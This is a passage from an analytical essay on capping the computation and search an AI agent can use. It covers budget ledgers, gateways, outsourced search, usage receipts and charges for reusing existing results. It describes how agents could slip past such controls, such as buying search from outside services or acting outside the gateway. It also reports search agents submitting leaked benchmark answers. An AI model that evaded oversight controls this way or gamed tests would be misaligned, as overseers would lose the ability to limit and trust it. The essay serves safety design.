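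available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

In the example, A's right to pay would have stayed in the uncertain category. The system would have refused B's request for another payment, and A's late payment would have been the second and last.

This safety can leave some of the budget frozen for a long time or lost for good, and it requires the system to decide in advance who may spend what. Zhu and Wang prove that if two agents lose contact, no protocol can both let either of them spend the same remaining unit at will and guarantee that only one does. Neither agent can tell whether the other has already spent it.

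Double counting is another risk when branches of the tree rejoin. If two subagents report balances that both derive from the same 10,000 tokens, a reviewer who adds the balances will get 20,000. Zhu and Wang therefore track which units each agent holds, and their system blocks merges of overlapping shares.

An exhaustive search of a small model of the design, with two budget units and two actors, reached 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. A working prototype passed ten scenarios in which the testers killed its processes nine times. When the testers deliberately restored the refund after a timeout, the checks caught the error. These tests cover only small cases, and the general result depends on the proofs.

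### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang list nine assumptions. The table restates them in plainer terms and gives the result for which each is needed.

| Assumption | Result that needs it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a budget or a share of one | The ledger always balances |
| Each change to the ledger happens completely or not at all, and survives a crash | The ledger always balances |
| The system issues each budget once and never reverses a final decision | The ledger always balances |
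| The system identifies each outside action correctly and charges it to the right resource | Outside actions stay within budget |
| The gateway carries out a repeated request only once and rejects new requests made under an expired share | Outside actions stay within budget |
| Every action has a maximum charge that the gateway can enforce | Outside actions stay within budget |
| Signed evidence about outcomes is complete and never contradictory | Outside actions stay within budget |
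| Agents have no way to act on the outside world except through the gateway | Outside actions stay within budget |
| Software that connects the system to other protocols preserves every identifier and amount | The results apply to a real system |

A balanced ledger is much easier to guarantee than a limit on agents' outside actions. The ledger guarantee requires only the assumptions about the system's own records, while the limit also requires the five about the gateway and the evidence it receives.

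The requirement that agents act only through the gateway is called *complete mediation*. It means that every action with an outside effect passes through a checkpoint that can record or refuse it. An agent that still has an old password for a supplier's website can break this requirement without changing the ledger. An agent can also break it by asking a volunteer for help from an email account that the gateway doesn't control.

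*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* gives a reason to put such a checkpoint outside the agent. Nobody can examine every plan a general-purpose agent might generate, but a small, trusted program that refuses forbidden actions is much easier to verify and works the same way whatever the agent was trying to do.

### A ledger that balances

Suppose all nine assumptions hold and, with invented figures, a parent agent has 100,000 tokens and $10. It keeps 25,000 tokens and $4, and gives 25,000 tokens and $2 to each of three subagents. One of them, subagent C, pays its $2 to an outside AI service, which uses 4 million tokens to search through possible actions and return the best one it finds.

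| | Tokens allowed | Tokens used | Dollars allowed | Dollars spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 25,000 | 21,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Subagent A | 25,000 | 24,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Subagent B | 25,000 | 18,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Subagent C | 25,000 | 9,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100,000 | 72,000 | 10 | 2 |

Every check passes. The allowances add up to the parent's budget in both resources, so the plan would have been acceptable before it ran. No agent exceeds its share. The payment goes through the gateway, which sets aside $2, receives a signed confirmation and records the money as spent. Yet the outside search used 4 million tokens, 40 times the whole token budget, and none of them appear in the ledger.

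The proof is correct, but its induction covers only a parent, its children and their children, and the outside service is none of these. If subagent C had started a subagent to do the search, the conservation rule would have limited that subagent to whatever remained of C's 25,000 tokens. Armstrong's robot escaped its penalty by building a helper. Budget conservation prevents an agent from gaining anything that way, but the agent can still hire an outside service.

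The dollar column limits the purchase only loosely. At this service's price of 50 cents per million tokens, the parent's $10 could buy 20 million tokens of search, or 200 times its token budget. Zhu and Wang allow one resource to replace another inside their ledger only if the designer has authorised an exchange rate. Subagent C made such an exchange anyway by buying computation outside the ledger.

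Tools can leave the same gap even on the firm's own machines. Suppose an agent calls an optimisation program that runs on 1,000 processors for 30 seconds. A budget like that of Talluri and colleagues would record one tool call and 30 seconds, but the program would have used more than eight processor-hours. The firm can close this gap itself by measuring the use of its own processors and counting all of it against the agent's budget, but it has no such access to a supplier's machines.

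These systems therefore prove that accounting can be exact inside a boundary if every outside action passes through a checkpoint. They establish only what the checkpoint recorded about a supplier's work, such as the number of calls and the price. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a perfectly conserved ledger does not prove that a provider reported its true cost.

Complete mediation still helps a firm control outsourced search. If every order passes through the gateway, the firm has a full list of the suppliers its agent hired and can refuse an order before the search begins. The firm lacks only a measure of how much work each order sets off.

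### Could suppliers return usage receipts?

Suppliers could provide that measure by reporting their own resource use. The consultancy in the delivery example could send its recommendation with a signed statement that the simulations took 5,000 processor-hours. The firm could set its gateway to withhold payment until the statement arrives, or allow its agent to buy only from suppliers that provide one. The firm would still have to decide how much of the reported work to count against the agent's budget.

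A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement can still be false. A supplier that charges by the token has a reason to overstate how many it used. One that charges a fixed price may prefer to understate the number, because agents with tight caps would favour suppliers that use less of their allowance. Honest suppliers can also disagree about what to include. Zhu and Wang mention hidden tokens, cancelled requests and charges that arrive later. If a provider can leave these out, the proof covers only the figure it reported, not the eventual bill.

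A receipt also comes too late to enforce a cap. When subagent C finds out that its supplier used 4 million tokens, the search is over and C already has the answer. To prevent this, the order would have to state a maximum, and the supplier would have to stop there. The system could then reserve that maximum, as it reserves money for a payment. Subagent C never had more than 25,000 tokens, so the gateway would have refused an order for 4 million. Zhu and Wang apply the same principle to charges of every kind, saying that a system can't guarantee a firm limit if it includes a provider that can exceed the agreed maximum.

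Suppliers often have suppliers of their own. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose passing signed reports up the chain. Suppose a firm hires a consultancy, which hires a computing company. The consultancy monitors the computing company and sends the firm a signed summary of that company's work, including an entry such as "5 GPU-hours" (hours of use of a graphics processor). The firm doesn't monitor the computing company itself, so it has to trust the consultancy's monitoring, perhaps because an independent body has certified it.

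This works only if each supplier discloses the next one. Tomašev and colleagues note that a business may not want its client to know who its suppliers are. If the consultancy leaves out the computing company, the firm receives a shorter chain of reports with valid signatures and cannot tell from the chain that a report is missing. Duplicates are easier to handle. If two subagents might submit the same receipt for a search they both used, an order number on each receipt would let the gateway count it once.

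A firm that spends $2 on a search has little power to demand any of this. It can choose a supplier that already offers receipts, though there may be few. A large customer, or a group of customers who agree on a common format, would have more influence.

### What current agent protocols carry

Ye and Tan found that the main protocols for connecting agents standardised communication but did not govern how much an agent may consume. Zhu and Wang reviewed a wider set of protocols nine months later. The table follows their descriptions.

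| Protocol | What it carries | Limit on resources |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connections between models and tools, with permission to use them | None described |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Discovery of other agents and exchange of tasks | None described |
| AIP | Identity, permissions, the origin of a request and a record of completion | A dollar ceiling that can only shrink as agents delegate |
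| Attenuating Authorization Tokens | Permissions that each holder can narrow before passing them on | Limits on tools, length of chain and lifetime |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents (a draft) | Who made the original request and which agents have acted on it | No running balance |

AIP comes closest to a budget, but its ceiling applies to each credential and is not a running balance. Suppose an agent with a credential for $10 gives each of two subagents a credential for $10. Neither subagent has more authority than its parent, yet together they could spend $20. The software that runs the agents has to add up the spending. Payment systems such as x402 attach a price to each request, but the ledger above already recorded prices. Zhu and Wang's review mentions no protocol that reports how much computation a supplier used to produce an answer.

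*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes the broader problem as unsolved. When one agent delegates a goal to another, authority, deadlines, accountability and the right to cancel have to carry over along with the budget. Zhu and Wang's system deals with the budget in detail, and they explain how it could work with existing protocols. For example, a task sent through A2A would include a signed certificate stating the subagent's share of the budget, such as $40 and six calls to outside services.

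The same message could include a maximum for the supplier's own computation, and the supplier could return a usage receipt with the answer. Adding those two fields would be a modest technical change, but making suppliers fill them in and checking that the figures are true would be much harder.

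## What should an agent be charged for results that others have already found?

A usage receipt can cover search that a supplier runs to fill an order. Suppose instead that the delivery agent orders nothing and reads a five-year-old article that recommends moving the same departure by twenty minutes. The simulations behind the article inform the agent's choice just as the consultancy's would have, but nobody ran them for the agent, and no gateway can block them because they finished years ago. The agent's reading adds only the computation needed to send and read a few pages.

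This makes existing results the hardest case for an *attribution rule*, a rule for how much of other people's work to charge to an agent. The rule suggested earlier would count work only if it informed the agent's choice and would not have been done without the agent's order, so it would charge nothing for the article.

It is hard for an agent to avoid using existing results. They include published research, databases, and the agent's own language model, which a developer trained before the agent had a task. Some results are valuable because few people know about them. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke describe using GPT-5 on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It found published solutions to ten problems that an online list had not marked as solved.

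### Prices as free findings

Market prices summarise search too. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 paper by the economist Friedrich Hayek, gives the example of tin. If someone discovers a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, other users don't need to know which happened. They see a higher price and use less, and the effect spreads to tin's substitutes and to everything made from tin. An agent that reads the price of diesel likewise gets a summary of what many traders have found out, with almost no computation.

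Traders may have little reason to pay for information that anyone can read for free. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, a trader can pay c to learn something about an asset's future return, while other traders see only the price. Nobody would pay c if the price revealed everything, but if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and a trader could gain by paying. The market settles where the price reveals only part of what the informed traders know, because random changes in supply hide the rest, and where those traders' gains just cover c.

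When some traders pay and others don't, the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures how much the traders dislike risk, and n is the ratio of the variation in returns that the information predicts to the variation that nobody can predict. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of the information. Halving the cost of the information raises that share to 95%, so people who read the price for free learn more when search is cheaper.

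Informed traders recover their search costs by buying from uninformed traders when the price is too low and selling to them when it is too high. An uninformed agent that trades in this market therefore helps pay for the search, but it can read the price for free. The market needs no sponsor, unlike the prediction markets described earlier.

A charge against an agent's cap would only reduce what the agent may still use. It would not pay the researchers and traders who did the searching. A designer can therefore choose the charge for its effect on the agent and leave their rewards to other arrangements.

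### Three possible charges

Suppose a finding took 1,000,000 units of computation to produce and has 10,000 readers, one of which is an agent with a cap of 50,000 units. If each comparison takes one unit and leverage follows the Pareto distribution used earlier, the best action from the agent's own search would have an average leverage of about 396. The best action from the million-unit search would average about 1,772. There are at least three ways to charge the agent for reading the finding.

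| Charge | Amount | Such findings the cap allows | Information needed | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost of one more reader | Nearly 0 | As many as the agent can read | Computation used to fetch and read the finding | The agent's operator |
| Equal share of the original cost | 100 | 500 | Original cost and number of readers | The searcher may know the cost, and a publisher can count some readers |
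| Cost of finding it again | 1,000,000 | None | Computation a new search would take | Nobody, unless someone repeats the search or estimates its cost |

Engineers already use the first charge when they measure efficiency. *LazyAgent* (2026) counts the tokens used in each step of an agent's work and counts a stored result as zero. On 28 follow-up tasks in data science, reusing stored results reduced one system's total from 698,928 tokens to 291,942. This method is sensible for predicting a bill, but a limit on leverage based on it would loosen as the agent relied more on earlier search, because the recorded total would fall.

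An equal share limits the readers as a group, but it lets each reader use everything found with the group's combined allowance. It looks fairer because 10,000 charges of 100 units add up to exactly the 1 million units the search used. But at 100 units each, the agent could read 500 such findings before reaching its cap of 50,000 units. The searches behind those findings used 500 million units, which is 10,000 times the agent's allowance and equals the combined allowances of all 10,000 readers if they have the same cap.

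Splitting the charge among readers also treats equally powerful findings differently. With 20 readers, each share would be 50,000 units, which is the agent's whole cap. With 19, the share would exceed the cap, and the agent could not read the finding. An obscure result would be off limits, while a famous one would use almost none of the cap. A publisher can't count people who receive a copy from a friend, and nobody knows how many readers will come later. The first reader would have to be charged the full million units or a share based on a forecast. The count would also have to treat an agent and its subagents as one reader. Otherwise, starting more subagents would reduce the charge.

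Only the third charge stops the agent. It would also stop the agent from reading a textbook, which may summarise hundreds of findings of this size. The charge for the agent's own language model would exceed the cap before the agent did anything. A designer could exempt whatever is freely available, much as the European Union exempts public synthetic data when it counts the computation behind a model. But the finding in the example may also be freely available, so the exemption could remove the charge in the case the charge was meant to cover.

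The amount of work needed to find a result again is also poorly defined. The original million units may include mistakes that a second searcher would avoid, and knowing that an answer exists makes it easier to find. Researchers have measured a price for a few kinds of search. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per attempt. About 3% of attempts succeeded, which implies roughly $10,000 per solution. But this average is a poor guide to the price of any one result, and the test can't provide a price for the 63 problems that remained unsolved.

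### How much work does reading an answer replace?

Tests of AI systems offer a way to measure this, because people often post the questions and answers online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three tests: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They recorded every web address the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any address appeared to lead to a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

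They flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% in GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on flagged questions than on the others, and another's was about 20 points higher. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the test and submitted that instead.

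The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This is good evidence that the agents had used the posted answers, although each agent had only 80 to 86 flagged questions on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA, agents did no better on flagged questions than on others. The researchers checked only web addresses, so they missed answers posted elsewhere and could have flagged pages that contained no answer.

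Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also checked the contents of the pages. They followed an agent called Tongyi Deep Research through six sets of medical questions and compared its provisional answers before and after it found the correct answer online. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the agent found the correct answer online 39 times, and its accuracy rose from 8% to 90% in a single step. On MedMCQA it did so 769 times, and its accuracy rose from 19% to 79%. These increases are somewhat too large as a measure of work replaced, because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong.

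An agent may also find an answer it didn't need. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 97% with web search turned off and 99% with it on. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar check on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A group of agents had reached 11 answers by unintended routes. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, 8 answers were still correct.

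Charging an agent for all the resources needed to rediscover a result whenever it opened such a page would therefore often overstate how much the page had helped. A designer could run the agent on a sample of tasks with and without a source, as Han and colleagues did. Comparing the results measures how much the source helps the agent, which may matter more for a limit on leverage than the resources originally used to produce the source.

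### Agents that reuse each other's work

Copying test answers is an unintended result of evaluation, but developers are now building systems in which agents reuse results on purpose. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) gives an example of how reuse affects what a meter records. A single agent that learned from its own experience needed 500 questions to reach a success rate of 62%. Ten agents that shared their experience reached the same rate after 50 questions each. The total was 500 either way, but a meter on any one of the ten would have recorded a tenth of the work.

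*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a large model writes a plan for a new kind of task, and a small model adapts the stored plan when a similar task arrives. This halved costs on average while keeping about 97% of the accuracy. On the GAIA benchmark, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27 and accuracy from 37.6% to 37.0%. *Workload-Aware Caching for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports up to 64.7% less waiting when agents reuse the results of single steps.

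An operator who stores its own agents' plans could at least have counted the work when it was done, but this is harder when strangers' agents did the work. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a shared library of action records from more than 30 models. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, access to the library raised the average success rate from 47% to 55%, and a better method of choosing records raised it to 64%. The two models whose token use they measured on ALFWorld and WebArena, a set of website tasks, used 11–34% fewer tokens per solved task.

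These gains came from records of similar tasks. In a separate trial with one model, the library also contained solutions to the test tasks themselves. The model's success rate on WebArena was 17% with no library, 20% with records of similar tasks, and 40% when the exact solutions were added. Exact matches should be rare in practice, but an agent looking for a particular high-leverage action needs only one match.

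A shared library could also supply some of the information needed to calculate an equal share, because it can record who contributed each item and who retrieved it. In the ALFWorld library, 31 small contributors supplied 1.4% of the material but 32% of what agents retrieved. Kim, He and colleagues conclude that credit should depend on how often agents use a contribution and how much it helps. *Agora* (2026) describes a shared memory for research agents that also tracks attribution. Neither kind of record would include a reader who got the result elsewhere.

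Reusing earlier results does not always help. *AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) halved token use by storing common sequences of plans, but agents that followed the stored sequences blindly did worse, for example when another agent had already taken the object they were going to fetch. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that a larger pool of shared memories did not necessarily improve performance. The delivery agent would have a similar problem with a five-year-old article if the roads had changed since it was written. It would have to check the article's recommendation, though that would use little of its cap.

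### Limiting only what is new to the world

One response is to accept a charge of nearly zero and claim less for the cap. The cap would then limit how far an agent can go beyond what others already know. Suppose others have compared N possible actions and the agent compares n more, drawn from the same distribution. Each action is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the chance that the best is one of the agent's is

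n/(N + n)

With N at 1,000,000 and n at 50,000, this chance is 4.8%, so the agent will usually do no better than the best action on record. This is somewhat reassuring, because a published action was available to others before the agent existed, and anyone who wants to guard against it can read about it too.

But an action can be described in the literature for years without anyone taking it. The delivery agent may be the first reader of the article who can move that departure, and the effect on the region's freight is the same whether or not the idea is new.

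The formula also assumes that the agent draws at random, but it could start from the best result so far. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, give an example from EinsteinArena, a website where agents post solutions to open mathematical problems. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The record was 593. One agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped very slightly. Another agent improved this arrangement by choosing a quantity that was easier to minimise, which reduced the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact solution. Agents later extended the method to 600 spheres and, with a further idea, to 604. A cap on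 the second agent would have covered only its own steps, which were enough to set a record because it started from the first agent's arrangement.

Deciding what counts as already known is also hard. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 Erdős conjectures that a public list labelled open. The project classed 13 as addressed, 8 of which already had solutions in the literature. If specialists can miss published solutions for years, a designer can't easily predict what an agent with access to all published work might find in it.

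The stock of existing results can also grow in response to demand. A consultancy that expects many agents to ask about freight could run its simulations in advance and sell the results from a catalogue. The agents' expected demand would together cause the search, even though no single order would. Agents can also add to the stock by accident. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses websites that automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages, so one agent's queries may reveal parts of its search to later agents. A designer could treat only results from before a cut-off date as free, but would then need a reliable date for every result.

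### Limiting access or actions instead

Others may conclude that, if leverage depends on what an agent knows, the designer should limit what it may read instead of how much it computes. Wang and colleagues recommend this for tests, with every agent given the same isolated collection of sources. If the delivery agent had a fixed library, someone would have to choose the documents, but the designer would not need to know how much computation went into each one.

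Filters on the open web are much weaker. Han and colleagues found that people had posted unrestricted copies of restricted datasets, sometimes after removing the marker text that would have identified them. Perplexity's date filter depends on information that some pages lack. Even a curated collection can contain the answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions but had a 78% leakage rate on a test made from PubMed articles. An instruction is weaker still, because it works only if the agent follows it or something else enforces it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that forbids a research agent from reading the findings of others working on the same task.

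Limiting what an agent can access doesn't remove what its model learned in training, and it makes the agent less useful. Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search the web. An agent that buys anything also has to see prices.

The remaining option is to limit actions. A gateway could block any change that moves a departure by more than five minutes unless a person approves it. It would then stop the twenty-minute change whether the idea came from the agent's own search, a consultancy, an article or a price. Because the gateway needs no information about earlier search, this option avoids every difficulty with the three charges.

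However, the designer has to know which actions to restrict, and a high-leverage action may look routine. Moving a departure by four minutes might matter more than moving it by twenty. The designer is therefore back to defining a large effect, which a cap on resources was supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing restrictions is easier for an agent with a narrow task, because the designer can list the few kinds of action it needs and forbid the rest. A general assistant needs far more kinds of action, so the designer is more likely to allow one whose effects nobody has foreseen.

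## How could outside search be charged to the agent that commissioned it?

Commissioned search is easier to charge to an agent than results that already existed. It happens after the agent requests it, it often leaves an order or an invoice, and the searcher may still have records of the work. To count it, a designer has to decide which outside work to charge to the agent and how much of the agent's cap that work should use.

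The first decision raises a difficulty that Kinniment noted in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. The agent should be accountable for thinking that it delegates or leaves to a successor, but not for all future human thinking. A commenter on the post considered making the agent want efficient thinking from every agent it creates or helps to create, but expected this to be hard and thought it might limit the agent's capabilities. "Helps to create" could also cover almost anything, including delivering a textbook to a student who later becomes an engineer.

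The rule suggested earlier counts only work that informed the agent's choice and depended on its order, so it leaves out the hauliers who replan after the delivery agent moves its departure. Timing alone wouldn't always exclude them, because their new routes could change diesel prices, which the agent might read before its next decision. The agent would then have both caused their planning and used the result. The hauliers are still excluded because the agent didn't order their planning, but the word "order" describes hiring a consultancy much better than offering a prize or asking a favour.

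### Payment, request or cause

A designer could define commissioned search by payment (the agent gave something of value for the work), by request (the agent asked for it) or by cause (the work would not have happened without the agent). The table shows the result of each test for three searchers and for the hauliers, whom the rule should leave out.

| Searcher | Payment | Request | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
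| Hired analyst | Counts | Counts | Counts, except for work the analyst would have done anyway |
| Losing entrant for a prize | Does not count | Counts only if a public announcement is a request | Counts whatever the entrant did because of the prize |
| Unpaid volunteer | Does not count | Counts if the agent asked | Counts |
| Hauliers who replan | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

Even in the easy case of the analyst, the tests can give different amounts. Suppose the agent pays for a 20-hour study, and the analyst would have spent 12 of those hours on the same question for another client. The payment and request tests count all 20 hours, while the cause test counts only the other 8.

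A test based on completed payments can miss most of the search that a prize prompts. In the contest described earlier, five rivals examined an average of 200 candidates each, and only one rival won the money. The test would count about 200 of the 1,000 candidates, although the agent received the best submission from all five searches. Counting offers of payment as well as completed payments would include the losers' searches.

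Under the request test, the volunteer's work counts only if the agent asked for help. If a stranger sees the agent's plans on a public site and spends a weekend working out a better one to send in, nobody requested or paid for that work. The cause test includes the stranger's work, but it also includes the hauliers.

The cause test can also undercount. If two agents order the same report on the same morning, and the consultancy would have run its simulations for either order alone, then neither order was necessary and the test charges neither agent.

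A combination works better than any of the three alone. The rule could count outside work if it informed the agent's choice and the agent paid for it, offered to pay for it or asked for it. The operator could then deduct any work it can prove would have happened anyway, for example with a dated contract between the analyst and the other client. This rule covers the analyst, the losing entrants and any volunteer the agent asked, but not the hauliers. Two agents that ordered the same report are both charged in full, because neither can show that the work would have been done without an order from a capped agent. The only remaining gap is the stranger's unprompted help, which the rule doesn't count.

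### Computation consumed and computation commissioned

The blog post *The King and the Wizard* separates the energy an AI system consumes directly, X, from the energy it may commission, control or access, Y. In its main example, an agent on a small desktop computer decides its model isn't good enough for a task. It writes a training script, charges $47 to its owner's credit card and has a cluster of processors train a better model. The agent consumes about 0.1 kilowatt-hours thinking about this and commissions 500 kilowatt-hours, so Y/X is 5,000.

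The figures are only illustrative, and $47 would hardly pay for 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, let alone the processors. If a processor that draws one kilowatt rents for $2 an hour, $47 buys about 24 kilowatt-hours, and the ratio falls to roughly 235. The search the agent commissioned would still use far more energy than the agent's own meter would record.

The distinction would need changes before an attribution rule could use it. The post's definition of Y includes energy that an agent could commission but hasn't, whereas the rule should count only what the agent actually commissioned. The post also counts all computation, including the training run in its example, but a limit on leverage search concerns only computation that compares possible actions.

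The cap should also apply to the sum X + Y instead of the ratio. An agent that uses 10 units itself and commissions 1,000 has a ratio of 100. It could lower the ratio to 10 by wasting another 90 units of its own, without reducing the outside search. In the delivery example, the agent may have used 30 seconds of processor time, but the sum is a little over 5,000 processor-hours, or about 82 years' allowance at ten minutes a day.

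Charging an agent for work by people requires converting that work into the units of the agent's cap. A cap in units of energy would barely count human analysis, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and so uses only 0.4 kilowatt-hours during a 20-hour study. A commenter on Kinniment's post proposed charging for negentropy, roughly the physical order that a process uses up, and said this would leave a system "genuinely bounded". Negentropy would provide a common unit for brains and processors, but it would not settle whose account to charge.

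Counting comparisons fits the purpose of the cap better. The researcher hired for 20 hours in the earlier example assessed 200 options. At the consultancy's rate of 3.6 seconds per comparison, that equals 12 minutes of processor time, slightly more than the delivery agent's daily allowance. This figure probably understates the contribution of a good analyst, who examines options that are far more promising than those a random search would examine.

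### Counting the suppliers' suppliers

Suppliers buy computation too, so a receipt for computation on the consultancy's own processors may cover only part of the work. *Embodied compute* is all the computation behind a purchased result, including computation by the supplier's own suppliers. Economists calculate similar totals with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to trace how industries depend on one another's products.

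Suppose a consultancy uses 10 units of computation directly for each report and also buys 2 calls to a language model. The model's provider uses 5 units directly for each call. It also buys one of the consultancy's reports for every five calls, to keep its model's information current, so each call takes 0.2 of a report. Let m_R be the embodied compute of a report and m_C that of a call. Then

m_R = 10 + 2m_C

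m_C = 5 + 0.2m_R

Putting the second equation into the first gives m_R = 20 + 0.4m_R, so m_R is 20/0.6, or 33.3. A call embodies 11.7 units.

The same reasoning works for any number of products. Let d be the row of direct amounts, here (10, 5). Let A be a table in which each column lists what one unit of a product takes from the others:

| | For one report | For one call |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0 | 0.2 |
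| Calls | 2 | 0 |

A product's embodied compute is its direct computation plus whatever its inputs embody, so m = d + mA. Solving for m gives

m = d(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The formula gives the same total as following the chain back one step at a time:

| Work included | Units added | Charge so far |
|---|---|---|
| The consultancy's own computation | 10 | 10 |
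| The 2 model calls | 10 | 20 |
| The 0.4 of a report that those calls take | 4 | 24 |
| The 0.8 of a call behind that part of a report | 4 | 28 |
| Everything further back | 5.3 | 33.3 |

Each pass through the loop adds 40% as much as the previous one, so the total is finite. If each call took half a report, producing each report would use up another whole report, leaving none to sell however many were produced.

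The stopping point can determine whether the agent may buy the report. An agent with a cap of 25 units could buy it if the charge were 10, which counts the supplier alone, or 20, which adds the supplier's direct suppliers, but not if it were 33.3. A short boundary also recreates the original problem at the supplier. If the charge covered only the consultancy's own processors, the consultancy could reduce it from 10 to zero by renting all its computing from another company, and the agent would receive the same report.

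Even the whole chain excludes some computation that a designer might want to count. The 5 units per call cover running the model but not training it. If training took a billion units and the model answers a billion calls over its lifetime, each call is charged one more unit, and the charge for a report rises to 36.7. That extra unit is an equal share of past work, so it has the weaknesses of equal shares discussed earlier. Counting still earlier inputs would eventually include the education of the people who wrote the software. Input-output analysis avoids this by counting, by convention, only what suppliers use to meet current orders.

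The formula also uses averages, while the cause test measures what one order changed. Suppose the delivery agent's order prompts the consultancy to run a 5,000-hour simulation, which it sells to 100 clients in all. The average is 50 hours per report, but the order caused all 5,000. Carbon accountants also choose between dividing up a total and estimating the effect of a decision. For commissioned search, 5,000 hours is the better measure because it covers the search that the agent's order caused and that informed its choice.

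### Double counting and estimates in carbon accounts

When companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, they try to include emissions from work they buy from others. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own chimneys and vehicles, and Scope 2 covers those from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of the supply chain, from the suppliers' factories to the customers' use of the product. An agent's own processor time resembles Scope 1, and most of the search it commissions would belong in Scope 3.

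Scope 3 accounts count the same emissions many times by design, since a steelmaker's direct emissions also appear in the accounts of the carmaker and the taxi firm. The same would happen with computation. The consultancy and the model provider together use 33.3 units to deliver one report to the agent. If each buyer in the loop also recorded all the computation embodied in its purchases, the agent would record 33.3 units, the consultancy 38.9 and the provider 22.2. The total would be 94.4 units, almost three times the computation actually used.

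When several agents buy the same report, each should be charged for the full search behind it. A cap on one agent limits the search behind that agent's choices, and that search is just as large if another agent has bought the same report. The double counting matters only if someone adds the accounts together. When a single budget covers several agents, as with the ledgers described earlier, the system should count each order once.

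A more serious weakness is that the method relies on estimates. Few companies can measure their suppliers' emissions, so many multiply what they spent by the industry's average emissions per dollar. A firm could do the same for computation. Suppose consultancies use an average of two processor-hours per dollar in fees, and the delivery agent pays $1,000 for its report. The firm would charge the agent 2,000 processor-hours, though the report actually took 5,000.

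An average like this works badly for a cap because the agent chooses its suppliers. If the charge per dollar is the same for every supplier, the agent does best to buy from whichever one searches most for the money, so the estimate will tend to be too low. The average may be tolerable for a whole economy, where high and low suppliers balance out, or for a company that picks suppliers for reasons unrelated to emissions. The designer could instead base the rate on the supplier that searches most per dollar, which would overcharge purchases from all the others, and reduce the charge only for suppliers that provide receipts.

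Small errors can also grow as they pass along the chain. If a model call takes 0.3 of a report instead of 0.2, the charge for a report rises from 33.3 to 50. Neither the agent nor the consultancy can directly observe how much of a report a model call takes.

### How the European Union counts training computation

Regulators have already written rules on indirect computation, though for training AI models rather than running agents. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and places extra duties on its provider, if the model's cumulative training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that total should generally include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

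Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that privately generates 100 samples of *synthetic data* (training material generated by an AI model) and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The Commission reasons that the developer needed all 100 to obtain those 10. The same reasoning applies to leverage search. A consultancy that compares several million changes and recommends one has used the rejected changes to find the good one, so charging the agent for only the winning simulation would miss nearly all of the search.

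The guidelines also list computation that providers need not count:

| Left out | Reason in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | It does not enhance the model's capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | It helps only through lessons learnt by humans |
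| Training a parent model used in distillation | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | None |

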